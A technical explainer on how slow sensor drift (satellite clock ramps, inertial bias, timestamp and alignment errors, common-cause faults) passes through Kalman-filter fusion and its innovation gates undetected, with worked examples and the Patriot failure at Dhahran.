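# Slow sensor drift in autonomous systems that fuse several sensors: how it leads to unsafe states and how to detect it

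## How an autonomous system combines its sensors into one estimate

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into a single state estimate, which covers a system's position, speed, attitude (the direction in which it points) and similar quantities. Drones, self-driving cars, spacecraft and mobile robots all depend on sensor fusion because no single sensor measures everything they need to steer. The system uses the state estimate to plan routes and issue motor commands, so errors in the estimate cause errors in its actions.

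Slow drift is a sensor error that is small at each reading but persists or grows. It is harder to handle than a large error, such as a position fix that puts a car in the next town, which simple software can discard. The fusion filter, the algorithm that combines the sensor readings, can absorb drift a little at a time while the vehicle follows the resulting estimate. Here, slow drift means unintentional error from causes such as warming electronics or outdated calibration, though an attacker who can influence a sensor can exploit the same weakness.

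### Why one sensor is not enough

The standard pairing is an inertial measurement unit and a satellite receiver. The inertial unit contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the vehicle turns, and accelerometers, which measure how its speed changes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how software calculates position from these readings. The software adds up the turn rates to find the vehicle's orientation, uses that orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration, adds up what remains to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position. The unit can deliver up to a thousand readings per second and needs no outside signal, but the repeated adding turns a small constant error in the readings into a growing error in position.

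Inertial velocity errors typically grow with the square of time and position errors with the cube, according to *Adaptive Factor Graph-Based Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Fusion for Robust Positioning* (Ahamdi, Olama and colleagues, 2025). The cubic growth comes from the gyroscopes. If a gyroscope measuring tilt reads a constant 0.01 degrees per second too high, the error in the computed tilt grows in proportion to time. Subtracting gravity then leaves a false acceleration that also grows in proportion to time. Adding up this acceleration gives a velocity error that grows with the square of time, and adding up the velocity gives a position error that grows with the cube. This bias alone makes the position wrong by about 0.3 m after ten seconds and about 60 m after a minute. Cheap units do worse. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to an open-source autopilot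 for drones and ground vehicles, gives the inertial calculation "a few seconds" before its errors become too large.

Satellite positioning (GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts), by contrast, gives noisy fixes, but the noise does not accumulate, so the thousandth fix is normally about as good as the first. The documentation of PX4, another open-source autopilot, lists 0.8 m as a typical standard deviation for the horizontal error of an ordinary receiver. However, fixes arrive much less often than inertial readings, buildings reflect the signals, and tunnels block them.

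Satellite fixes limit the accumulated inertial error and let the filter estimate the inertial unit's biases, while the inertial unit tracks the vehicle's motion between fixes. In a loosely coupled system, the receiver computes its own position, and the filter uses the difference between that position and the inertial one. In a tightly coupled system, the filter uses the raw distance measurement to each satellite, which is more complicated to build but allows more detailed models of the errors.

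Both designs assume that the satellite position is stable over the long term. Where that assumption fails, the filter will shift a good inertial solution towards a bad satellite one.

### One cycle of a Kalman filter

Most fusion filters in navigation are Kalman filters or variants of them. A Kalman filter alternates between predicting where the vehicle should be and correcting that prediction with a measurement. A real filter tracks many quantities at once (PX4's tracks 24), but the logic is the same for a single number. The example here therefore tracks only a vehicle's position along a lane, in metres, with one position reading per second.

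At the start of a cycle the filter holds two numbers: the estimate x, and a variance P, which is the filter's own figure for how uncertain x is. Say x is 100 m and P is 0.16 m², a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The motion sensors now report that the vehicle has travelled a distance d of 10 m since the last reading. The prediction is

x⁻ = x + d,  P⁻ = P + Q

where Q is an allowance for error in the motion sensors. With Q at 0.04 m², the predicted position is 110 m and the variance rises to 0.20 m². Moving always costs some certainty.

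Then the position sensor delivers a reading z. The innovation, written ν, is the difference between the reading and what the filter predicted it would be, and S is the variance that the innovation ought to have:

ν = z − x⁻,  S = P⁻ + R

The designer supplies R, the variance of the sensor's noise. If R is 0.80 m², then S is 1 m², and innovations should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 m. A reading of 111 m gives an innovation of 1 m, which is ordinary.

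The gain K sets the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate:

K = P⁻ / S

Here it is 0.20 / 1, or 0.2. When the sensor is noisy compared with the prediction, the gain is small and the estimate stays close to the prediction; when the sensor is the more precise of the two, the gain approaches 1 and the estimate jumps to the reading. The update completes the cycle:

x = x⁻ + Kν,  P = (1 − K) P⁻

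The new estimate is 110.2 m. The new variance is 0.16 m², the same as at the start, so the variance calculation repeats every cycle and the gain stays at 0.2.

Now look at where the reading z appears in these formulas. It enters the innovation and the estimate, and nowhere else. The variances P and S and the gain K follow entirely from Q and R, which the designer chose before the vehicle moved. The filter would therefore report a standard deviation of 0.4 m whether its position sensor was in perfect health or ten metres off. USAFA's *Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a teaching unit from the United States Air Force Academy, makes the point about sensor faults in general: an undetected fault corrupts the estimate and leaves P as small as before. (Filters that adjust Q and R during operation exist, and they weaken this statement somewhat. Nonlinear filters weaken it too, because their formulas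 depend on the current estimate.)

In full-sized filters, a measurement of one quantity also corrects others. ArduPilot's guide gives the example of a satellite position fix, which adjusts velocity, attitude and gyroscope bias as well as position because the filter tracks how errors in these quantities are correlated. The gyroscope bias is a bias state, an extra quantity in the filter that represents a sensor's own constant or slowly changing error. Correcting several quantities at once is a great strength when the fix is sound, but it matters for drift because a wrong fix spreads its error to all of them.

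A filter does not have to treat all its sensors the same way. PX4 uses inertial data only for the prediction, so the inertial unit never has an innovation of its own, and an inertial error shows up in the innovations of the satellite receiver or the barometer instead. An innovation is the difference between a prediction and a reading, so by itself it does not show which of them is wrong.

### The normalised innovation squared and the gate

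To judge whether an innovation is suspiciously large, engineers compare it with the size it ought to have. The normalised innovation squared is

Z = ν² / S

or, for several measurements at once, Z = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is now a list of innovations and S the matrix of their expected variances and correlations. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the conditions under which the behaviour of Z is known exactly. The filter's models of motion and measurement must be linear and correct, the noise must be Gaussian with zero mean and independent from one reading to the next, and the variances in the filter must match the true ones. Innovations then have zero mean and are independent of each other, and Z follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements. Its average is m. For a single measurement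 that means an average of 1, with values above 9 (an innovation of more than three standard deviations) in only 0.27% of readings.

The filter rejects a measurement if the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction, exceeds a limit called the gate. It then continues with its prediction alone. With a gate at three standard deviations and one reading per second, a healthy system rejects a good measurement roughly every six minutes, which hardly matters. A wider gate rejects fewer good measurements but lets more bad ones in. PX4's *parameter reference* gives default gates of 2.6 standard deviations for heading, 3 for the magnetometer and 5 for satellite position. If errors were Gaussian, a gate of 5 would reject a good reading only about once in twenty days at one reading per second. Such a wide default suggests that the real errors of satellite receivers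 have far more outliers than a Gaussian model allows. After a long enough run of rejections, PX4 can attempt to reset its estimate to the rejected readings.

The gate also changes the statistics of the innovations it accepts. As Or proves, their Z values no longer follow the chi-square distribution, because the gate has cut off its tail, and their average is always below m. For one measurement, the average drops from 1 to about 0.97 with a gate at three standard deviations, and to about 0.77 with a gate at two. Software that tunes R from accepted readings without correcting for this will tend to set R too low, and the filter may then start rejecting valid measurements. A monitor that reads the innovations after the gate also needs to correct for the lower average.

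### Fusion by neural network

Much of the fusion in self-driving cars now uses neural networks instead, which combine the sensors at the level of features, patterns of numbers that summarise what each sensor has picked up. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of the field, calls this the most widely used approach. In *CRUISE* (2026), for example, separate networks turn lidar points, radar returns and camera images into features on a shared grid that represents the scene from above, and further layers combine them. Designers can train such a network to output an uncertainty along with its result. But this kind of fusion doesn't predict a measurement and subtract it from the real one, so it produces no explicit innovation or S, and a gate has nothing to test. Many vehicles pass the network's detections to a tracking filter, which does compute innovations, but by then the network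 has already combined the separate sensors, and their behaviour under changing conditions is a separate problem.

### Four ways for a sensor to go wrong

In the lane example, a faulty reading is the true position plus ordinary noise plus an extra error b. Types of fault differ in how b behaves over time.

A spike is a large b that lasts for one or a few readings. The gate is designed for spikes and handles them well. Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques*, injected a 0.3-second spike into a simulated satellite's sensors. The check on the normalised innovation squared detected it, the filter skipped the update, and the attitude estimate stayed accurate.

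A constant offset is a value of b that does not change, such as when a compass always points two degrees too far east. If the offset was there when the filter started, the estimate may settle around the wrong value. In the same satellite simulation, an extended Kalman filter (a version for nonlinear systems) followed the attitude closely but failed to correct a constant gyroscope bias.

In a ramp, b grows at a constant rate, so b = r(t − t₀), where r is the rate and t₀ is the time the fault begins. Real drift is seldom this linear, but over a few minutes a ramp is often a fair approximation and keeps the arithmetic manageable. Slow drift includes both the offset and the ramp, as long as the error is small at each reading. Chidambaram and colleagues use a check on a whole sequence of innovations for such faults and a single-reading check for spikes.

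In a dropout, the sensor delivers nothing. This is in one respect the mildest of the four faults, because the filter's variance responds to it. Without updates, P grows by Q every second, and after ten seconds the stated standard deviation for the vehicle in the lane has risen from 0.4 m to 0.75 m. Other software can detect this rise and slow the vehicle down. During a ramp that passes the gate, the stated standard deviation stays at 0.4 m.

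Offsets and ramps both break the assumption of zero-mean noise. Gammelli and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can predict, from systematic errors, which have reproducible causes and which a designer could in principle model and remove. They add that the distinction becomes less clear once a robot leaves the laboratory, because its surroundings and its own motion change how its sensors perform. Much slow drift falls between the two categories.

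### Untested states

A wrong estimate is often dangerous because it puts the system in an untested state, which is a combination of estimate, true situation and operating mode that no test or simulation covered. For example, a delivery robot might have one mode for pavements, in which it pays little attention to cars, and another for crossing roads. Its makers have tested it hundreds of times on pavements in pavement mode and hundreds of times on roads in crossing mode. Then its position estimate drifts sideways by a metre and a half, so the robot is standing in the road in pavement mode while its estimate places it on the pavement. The tests covered each of these conditions separately but never all of them together.

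No test programme can cover every situation an autonomous robot will meet, because these situations, as Gammelli and colleagues put it, "cannot be exhaustively specified in advance". Slow drift makes this problem worse because the estimate moves away from the true situation while each still looks normal by itself.

### A running example

The calculations that follow use the example of the vehicle in the lane. It takes one position reading per second. Its filter has a gain of 0.2, its innovations have a standard deviation of 1 m in normal operation, and its gate rejects any innovation larger than 3 m. The motion sensors work correctly, and the filter has no bias state for the position sensor. At time zero, the position sensor begins to drift by 0.05 m per second, so its readings are off by 3 m after one minute and 30 m after ten.

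The drift in the example, 0.05 m per second, is slow but not extremely slow. The Air Force Academy's classroom exercise uses a ramp of 3 m per second, which is sixty times faster. Before a flight, PX4 measures the drift of the satellite position while the vehicle stands still, and by default accepts anything below 0.1 m per second. A typical receiver shows about 0.01 m per second. The sensor in the example would pass this check because its drift is half the limit.

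## Listing the slow errors that each sensor can produce

To protect a system against slow drift, designers first need a list of the slow errors its sensors can produce. In a doctoral thesis on aircraft navigation, *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, Bhatti (2007) drew up such a list by collecting failure modes from the literature, grouping those that behave alike and writing a formula for each group. A list for a particular vehicle also needs to include a rate for each error and which other sensors the same cause can affect.

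A list of sensor errors is better started from causes than from symptoms. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* that a single symptom in the data can usually have several causes, so the data alone seldom reveal the actual one. They list three unintentional causes: failed vehicle components, faulty or badly designed sensors, and healthy sensors in conditions that they cannot measure properly. Designers can easily overlook the third cause because nothing has broken.

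### Satellite clocks and orbits

A satellite receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the travel time of the signal, so a clock error of one nanosecond makes the distance wrong by 0.3 m. Errors are normally small. Montenbruck and Steigenberger (2025), in *The 2024 GPS accuracy improvement initiative*, report that the combined clock and orbit error of GPS was about 50 cm (root mean square) for more than a decade and has been about 30% lower since early 2024.

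Larger GPS errors are rare. A satellite has a fault when its error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy figure it broadcasts while its status is still "healthy". With the usual figure of 2.4 m, the limit is 10.6 m. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists seven such faults between January 2008 and March 2023. With about 30 satellites in service, that is about 1.7 faults per million satellite-hours. GPS's operators allow up to ten.

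Two of the seven faults were clock jumps, of 20 m and 27 m. Two more came from wrong orbit data, which misplaced the satellites sideways by 40 m and 1,700 m. The other three were clock ramps. On 2 October 2022, a satellite clock began to drift at 07:30, and the error crossed the limit at 14:50. Ramps in 2009 and 2010 crossed the limit after 30 and 15 minutes. If the ramps were steady and the limit was the usual one, the error grew by about 0.4 mm per second (1.4 m per hour) in 2022, and by roughly 6 mm per second in 2009 and 12 mm per second in 2010.

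The FAA gives the duration of the October 2022 fault as 70 minutes because it counts from when the error crossed the limit. The seven hours before that also matter for a fusion filter, because during that time it could have been taking in a distance error that was growing towards ten metres.

A tiny change in a clock's frequency can cause such a ramp. *A mathematical model for the atomic clock error in case of jumps* (2015) gives figures for a rubidium clock on a navigation satellite. In normal operation, the clock's unpredictable error after 6,000 seconds stays within 0.8 nanoseconds, or 0.24 m, with 95% probability. If the frequency jumps by one part in a trillion at the start of that period, the clock gains or loses a further 6 nanoseconds, or 1.8 m, by the end. This ramp of 0.3 mm per second is close to the rate of October 2022.

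Ageing makes clock faults more likely. The satellite with the 27 m jump on 25 January 2023 had been flying since July 2011 and had a design life of 12 years. It was running on its last clock, which The American Surveyor describes as unpredictable from January 2023 on. The clock went wrong again on 28 January, about an hour before the satellite's status changed to unhealthy, according to *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025). After another fault on 10 July, the operators took the satellite out of use.

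A good official performance record does not rule out slow drift. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2022* (Renfro, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPS met every commitment examined that year, despite the October ramp. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2023* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) reports one missed commitment, the limit on the share of time that satellites may spend in an unannounced fault.

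### How inertial errors grow

The bias of a gyroscope is its average output when it is not turning. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, gives two main reasons why this bias changes in the small silicon sensors that most drones and cars carry. Flicker noise in the electronics makes it wander, and temperature changes shift it, including those caused by the sensor's own current. Both also affect accelerometers. Most units contain a thermometer and can correct for temperature, but the relationship is often highly nonlinear, so some bias can remain. Errors in a gyroscope's scale and alignment act like a bias only while the vehicle turns, so a test at standstill does not detect them.

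The size of the bias depends mostly on the sensor's price. VectorNav, a manufacturer of inertial sensors, gives representative gyroscope biases of 100 degrees per hour for consumer units, 10 for industrial, 1 for tactical and 0.01 for navigation-grade units. The corresponding accelerometer biases run from 10 thousandths of gravity (10 mg) down to 0.01 mg. These are best-case figures, and in a moving vehicle whose filter estimates the gyroscope bias from satellite fixes, the remaining bias is typically five to ten times larger.

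The growth laws follow from the repeated adding-up described earlier. Let b_g be a constant gyroscope bias in radians per second, b_a a constant accelerometer bias in metres per second squared, and g gravity. Adding up the gyroscope bias once gives an angle error of

θ(t) = b_g t

Adding up the accelerometer bias twice gives a position error of

s(t) = b_a t² / 2

The gyroscope bias also reaches the position, through the subtraction of gravity. A small tilt error θ leaves a false horizontal acceleration of g sin θ, which is close to gθ, or g b_g t. Adding this up once gives a velocity error of g b_g t²/2, and adding it up again gives a position error of

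s(t) = g b_g t³ / 6

For example, an industrial unit might have a gyroscope bias of 10 degrees per hour (4.85 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second) and an accelerometer bias of 1 mg (0.0098 m/s²) when it loses its satellite fixes.

| Time without fixes | Tilt error | Position error from accelerometer bias | Position error from gyroscope bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.03° | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 60 s | 0.17° | 18 m | 17 m |
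| 10 min | 1.7° | 1.8 km | 17 km |

With sensor noise added, the total after a minute is about 40 m, which agrees with VectorNav's own figure for this grade.

The two position errors are equal at t = 3b_a / (g b_g), here after about 62 seconds, and from then on the gyroscope's is larger. This happens much sooner in other units. Woodman tested one with good accelerometers and gyroscope biases of 32 to 43 degrees per hour, for which the formula gives about half a second. In the test, gyroscope errors became the larger ones after 0.3 seconds. Over 500 one-minute runs with the unit lying still, the computed position drifted by 153 m on average, less than 2 m of it vertically. A tilt error would produce this pattern, since a small tilt puts almost all of the false acceleration into the horizontal.

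The cubic law holds only for short periods. USAFA's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* explains that navigation software which keeps itself level with respect to the Earth feeds its position error back into its attitude, which counteracts the tilt. The horizontal error then oscillates with a period of 84.4 minutes, the Schuler period, on top of any steady drift. For a constant gyroscope bias, the cubic formula is about 3% too high after ten minutes, but after an hour it gives nearly three times the actual error. VectorNav's figure of 39,000 km for a consumer unit after an hour is almost the circumference of the Earth, and is best read as an example of the formula failing over long periods.

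### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Clocks inside the system also drift, and the software that reads them can add further error. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a timing error that had been growing for 100 hours.

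After its radar detected a missile, the Patriot predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only the radar returns from a window around that point. This window, the range gate, served much the same purpose as the gate of a fusion filter. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds in 24-bit registers.

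One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. If the software cuts it off after 23 binary places, the stored value is too small by

0.1 − 838,860 / 2²³ ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds

per tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the error comes to 0.3433 seconds, exactly the figure in the GAO report:

| Hours of continuous operation | Timing error | Shift of the range gate |
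|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

(The shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m per second. The report's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 m. The battery would have missed the Scud either way.)

This is a drift rate of about one part in a million. A quartz watch that gains fifteen seconds a month drifts six times as fast. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at one site, and the error hardly mattered over that time.

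The Army had the data to predict the failure. On 11 February, Israeli users reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Tracking fails at 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that nobody ran the system that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

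For any error that accumulates, the list needs both the rate at which it grows and the longest time the system can run before something resets the error.

### Timestamps, alignment, dirt and seasons

A fusion filter needs an accurate timestamp for each measurement. If a sensor's timestamps are late by τ and the vehicle moves at speed v, the measurement appears vτ away from where it belongs. At 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond offset causes a 1-metre error. The same offset causes no position error when the vehicle is stationary, so a check in the garage may miss it. *CSAC Drift Modeling Considering GPS Signal Quality* (2024) describes how satellites keep their onboard clocks accurate by comparing them with a better reference, often GPS time. A system that corrects its clock using GPS time loses both its time reference and its position fixes when it loses GPS.

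Cameras and lidars (laser scanners) also need to know where they point relative to each other. A knock, vibration or a bracket that bends in the heat can change that angle, suddenly or over weeks. An error of half a degree moves an object 50 m away by 44 cm, and an object 5 m away by only 4 cm, so a calibration target close to the vehicle may not reveal it. Inertial units are even less forgiving. Woodman gives the example of a constant tilt error of 0.05 degrees, which leaves a false acceleration of 0.0086 m/s². By the law for a constant accelerometer bias, that is 3.9 m after 30 seconds. (Woodman's text gives 7.7 m, having left out the factor of one half.)

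Dirt on a lens or lidar window typically builds up over days and disappears at the next wash, so its effect follows a sawtooth pattern over time. Wear, by contrast, only increases. If a tyre loses 3 mm of a 300 mm radius, the wheel turns 1% more often per kilometre, and software that still assumes the old radius overstates the distance by 10 m per kilometre.

Changes in the scene can cause slow errors even when the sensors work correctly. Suppose a vehicle finds its position by matching lidar points to a map made in spring, and a hedge beside the road grows by 20 cm over the summer. The lidar measures the hedge correctly, but matching it to the old map can shift the computed position sideways. Snow and fallen leaves cause similar errors, and they can also make a neural network less accurate if its training images came from another season.

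A general rate would be of little use for errors from alignment, dirt, wear and scene, because these rates depend heavily on the mounting, the roads and the climate. A team can measure its own rates by repeating the calibration every few weeks and driving the same route in different seasons. Until it has those rates, it can list in the table only the effect of an error of a given size.

| Slow error | Physical cause | Shape over time | Rate or size | What else shares the cause |
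|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite clock | Frequency change, ageing | Ramp or jump | Ramps of 0.4 to 12 mm/s, calculated from FAA | Every receiver using that satellite |
| Satellite orbit | Wrong orbit data | Jump that lasts until new data arrive | 40 m and 1,700 m sideways (FAA) | Every receiver using that satellite |
| Gyroscope bias | Flicker noise, heat | Wandering offset | 0.01 to 100° per hour (VectorNav) | Accelerometers in the same housing |
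| Accelerometer bias | Flicker noise, heat | Wandering offset | 0.01 to 10 mg (VectorNav) | Gyroscopes in the same housing |
| Timestamp offset | Free-running clock, rounding | Ramp until reset | 3.4 ms per hour in the Patriot (GAO) | Every sensor using that clock |
| Camera–lidar alignment | Knocks, vibration, heat | Step or slow creep | 0.5° gives 44 cm at 50 m | Everything on the same bracket |
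| Dirt | Dust, salt, insects | Slow growth, sudden recovery | Measure on the vehicle | Sensors behind the same window |
| Tyre wear | Use | Slow growth | 1% of radius gives 10 m per km | The other wheels |
| Scene or season | Plants, snow, building work | Yearly cycle with steps | Measure on the route | Every sensor matched to the same map |

### Common-cause drift

Common-cause drift affects several sensors in the same way because they share a cause. The last column of the table is there to help find it. For example, a drone may carry three identical inertial units and compare them to find a faulty one. If the sun heats all three and their biases move the same way, the comparison won't reveal the drift. If only two drift this way, a majority vote will reject the good one. Ice can cause the same problem in several airspeed probes on one nose. Verma and Bernstein (2023), in *Real-Time Kinematics-Based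 Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this as a general limit of duplicated hardware, which may not detect systematic errors that affect all the sensors at once.

A short calculation shows how much protection this costs. Say each sensor has a probability p of drifting during a mission, and a fraction c of those drifts comes from a cause that affects all the sensors together. The probability that two sensors both drift is then roughly

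P ≈ cp + [(1 − c)p]²

If p is one in a thousand and the sensors share no causes of drift, both drift in one mission in a million. If a tenth of the drifts are shared, both drift in about one mission in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Adding a third sensor barely helps, because the shared term cp stays the same however many sensors there are. These numbers are only illustrative, and c is hard to estimate, but the shared term is negligible only if c is very small.

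Averaging has a similar weakness. In the lane example, replacing the one position sensor with the average of four would cut the noise variance R from 0.80 to 0.20 m², but if all four drift together, the average drifts as fast as each of them. The lower R also raises the filter's gain from 0.2 to about 0.36, so the estimate follows the shared drift more quickly.

The shared cause can lie far from the vehicle. In January 2016, as GPS's operators retired an old satellite, a software problem put an error of 13.7 microseconds into the signals of 15 of the 31 satellites. RNT Foundation's *15 of 31 GPS Satellites Had Errors* (2016) reports that for about 14 hours, a user anywhere on Earth had between one and six of the affected satellites in view. Chronos' *26 January 2016 GPS Event* places the error in the signal for civil time (UTC), so it threatened equipment that sets its clock by GPS. Two GPS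 clocks from different makers could both have picked up the same error.

In aviation, the FAA uses a probability of 1 in 100 million for a common-cause fault in GPS and 2 in 10,000 for one in Galileo, the European system. These values follow the operators' commitments rather than measured fault rates. *Efficient Monitoring of Constellation Clock Offset Faults in Advanced RAIM* (Blanch and Walter, 2026) proposes a monitor for one kind of common-cause fault, a clock offset common to a whole constellation.

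For a single vehicle, it helps to sort the list by cause and identify which sensors each cause would leave unaffected. If a car has two cameras and a lidar behind one windscreen, dirt on the glass can affect all three. It wouldn't affect the wheel-speed sensors, but they may well take their timestamps from the same clock as the cameras and lidar.

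## Calculating how far a slow error moves the estimate

A list of slow errors gives the rate at which each sensor's error can grow. The fusion filter determines how much of that error reaches the state estimate and how much stays in the innovation, where the gate could catch it. For simple filters, a few lines of algebra give both amounts, and nearly all of a slow drift ends up in the estimate.

### Why the innovation stops growing

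Take the vehicle in the lane, with its constant gain K. Let b(k) be the error of the position sensor at reading k, and e(k) the error of the estimate after the filter has used that reading. Noise averages to zero, so leave it out. The motion sensors are accurate, so the prediction carries the previous error forward unchanged:

ν(k) = b(k) − e(k−1),  e(k) = e(k−1) + Kν(k)

During a ramp, b grows by r from one reading to the next. The innovation therefore changes by r, minus whatever the last update added to the estimate's error, which was Kν(k−1). This gives

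ν(k) = r + (1 − K) ν(k−1)

Each reading adds r to the innovation and each update removes a share K of it. Growth stops when the two amounts are equal, at ν = r/K. Starting from zero, the full solution is

ν(k) = (r/K) [1 − (1 − K)ᵏ]

When r is 0.05 m and K is 0.2, the innovation settles at 0.25 m, a twelfth of the 3 m gate. The error of the estimate is b(k) − (1 − K)ν(k), so it eventually stays 0.2 m behind the sensor's error, which is equivalent to four seconds of drift.

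| Time since the drift began | Sensor error | Mean innovation | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 s | 0.50 m | 0.22 m | 0.32 m |
| 60 s | 3.0 m | 0.25 m | 2.8 m |
| 10 min | 30 m | 0.25 m | 29.8 m |

Individual readings also contain noise, and with the drift the gate rejects slightly more of them, about one in 280 instead of one in 370. Over ten minutes, that averages about two rejections, compared with 1.6 for a healthy sensor. The sensor would have to drift at 0.6 m per second, twelve times as fast, for the mean innovation to reach the gate's threshold.

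The rate r is the drift per reading, so a faster sensor makes drift harder to detect from any single reading. At ten readings per second, with the same motion error per second and the same noise in each reading, the best gain falls to about 0.07 and the innovation settles at only 0.07 m.

A sudden constant offset eventually disappears from the innovation altogether. If the sensor jumps by 2 m and stays there, the innovation starts at 2 m, which usually passes the gate, and falls to 0.2 m ten readings later because the estimate has absorbed most of the jump. This makes a lasting fault harder to detect as it continues, as simulations in *The Influence of Satellite Configuration and Fault Duration Time* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) showed.

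Textbook treatments sometimes ignore that the filter's estimate follows the drifting sensor. USAFA's classroom exercise approximates the innovation under a ramp as noise plus the whole sensor error, so the innovation grows without limit, and a ramp of 3 m per second crosses the detection threshold after about five seconds. With a gain of 0.2, the recursion above gives a crossing at 21 seconds, after which the innovation levels off just above the threshold. With a slightly slower ramp, the average innovation would never cross the threshold.

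Simulations of a full-sized filter show the same pattern. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin added ramps of 0.1 to 2 m per second to the measured distance to one satellite during a simulated airliner flight. At 2 m per second, the innovation rose far above its expected standard deviation. At 0.2 m per second or less, it stayed at around one or two standard deviations. The simulation dates from when the US still deliberately degraded the civil GPS signal, a practice that ended in 2000, and the filter allowed for correspondingly large errors. A filter tuned for today's signals should detect slower ramps, but it will still miss those below some rate.

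When the measured distance to only one satellite drifts, measurements from the other satellites partly limit the position error. In a simulation in *Multi-Source, Fault-Tolerant, and Robust Navigation Method for Tightly Coupled GNSS/5G/IMU System*, the measured distance to one satellite drifted by 0.1 m per second for 100 seconds, reaching an error of 10 m. The position error reached 7.54 m without fault exclusion and 1.26 m with it. How much the drift affects the position estimate depends on where the satellites are in the sky and how heavily the filter weights each one.

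### Filters that also estimate velocity

Most navigation filters estimate velocity as well as position, and for them the innovation under a ramp returns to zero. The simplest example is the alpha-beta filter. *State Estimation* (2026) describes it as a Kalman filter whose gains the designer has fixed, which works because the gains often settle near constant values anyway. With a time T between readings, it predicts and corrects as follows:

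x⁻ = x + Tv,  x = x⁻ + αν,  v = v⁻ + (β/T)ν

Here v is the estimated velocity, v⁻ is its value before the update, and α and β are the two constants. Every update changes the velocity estimate by (β/T)ν, so the estimate can settle only if the mean innovation is zero. Under a ramp, it settles at the true velocity plus the drift rate, and the filter then correctly predicts each drifted reading.

The recursion for this filter, derived in the same way as before, is

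ν(k) = (2 − α − β) ν(k−1) − (1 − α) ν(k−2) + c(k)

where c(k) is the change in the drift per reading. For a ramp, c equals r at the first reading and zero at every later one, so the filter gets a single push and then recovers.

Suppose the lane vehicle loses its motion sensors while driving at constant speed, and an alpha-beta filter with α = 0.2 takes over. Serakos's formula in *A Kalman Filter for Tracking Constant Thrust Theater Ballistic Missiles*, β = 2(2 − α) − 4√(1 − α), gives a second constant of 0.022. Under the usual drift of 0.05 m per second, the mean innovation rises to 0.16 m after seven seconds, falls below 0.02 m after about 24 seconds and then stays close to zero, while the noise in the innovations still has a standard deviation of 1 m. After ten minutes the position is wrong by 30 m and the velocity by 0.05 m per second, but the innovations look exactly like those of a healthy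 sensor.

Any test that relies on these innovations has to catch the fault in its first half minute. Adding them up for longer doesn't help, because the mean innovations sum to r/β, or 2.2 m, however long the drift lasts.

If the drift itself speeds up, a trace remains. For a sensor error that accelerates at a, c(k) equals aT² at every reading, and the innovation settles where βν = aT²:

ν = aT² / β

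This trace can be tiny. If the sensor's error accelerates at 0.001 m/s², it reaches 180 m after ten minutes, while the mean innovation is 0.045 m. The mean innovation would reach the gate only at 0.067 m/s². Serakos describes the same behaviour for a moving target: the filter follows constant velocity without lasting error, lags by a constant amount under constant acceleration, and falls increasingly behind when the acceleration keeps growing. The filter cannot distinguish a moving target from a drifting sensor by position readings alone.

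Accelerometers do not remove this weakness. An accelerometer reads the same at any constant velocity, so even a perfect one cannot reveal an extra 0.05 m per second in the velocity estimate. Its readings would conflict with the change in estimated velocity at the start of the drift, but that change is small and the filter spreads it over many seconds.

### Why the stated uncertainty does not warn

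After ten minutes, the filter in the first example still reports a standard deviation of 0.4 m, but its estimate is wrong by almost 75 times that. A linear filter's variance calculation doesn't use the readings, so engineers can compute all the gains in advance and store them in a table, as Carpenter and D'Souza note in *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (2025), a NASA handbook. Engineers can also compute the reported standard deviation before departure, so it can't reflect a fault that begins on the way.

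The extended Kalman filter is a partial exception because a wrong estimate does change its computed variance, though the change may be negligible. A position error of 30 m changes the computed direction to a satellite 20,000 km away by about 1.5 millionths of a radian. The direction to a landmark 50 m away can change much more, but this may raise or lower the computed variance, because the filter still has no measure of its actual error. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that an extended filter's computed variance matches the true variance only approximately, even when the filter is working normally.

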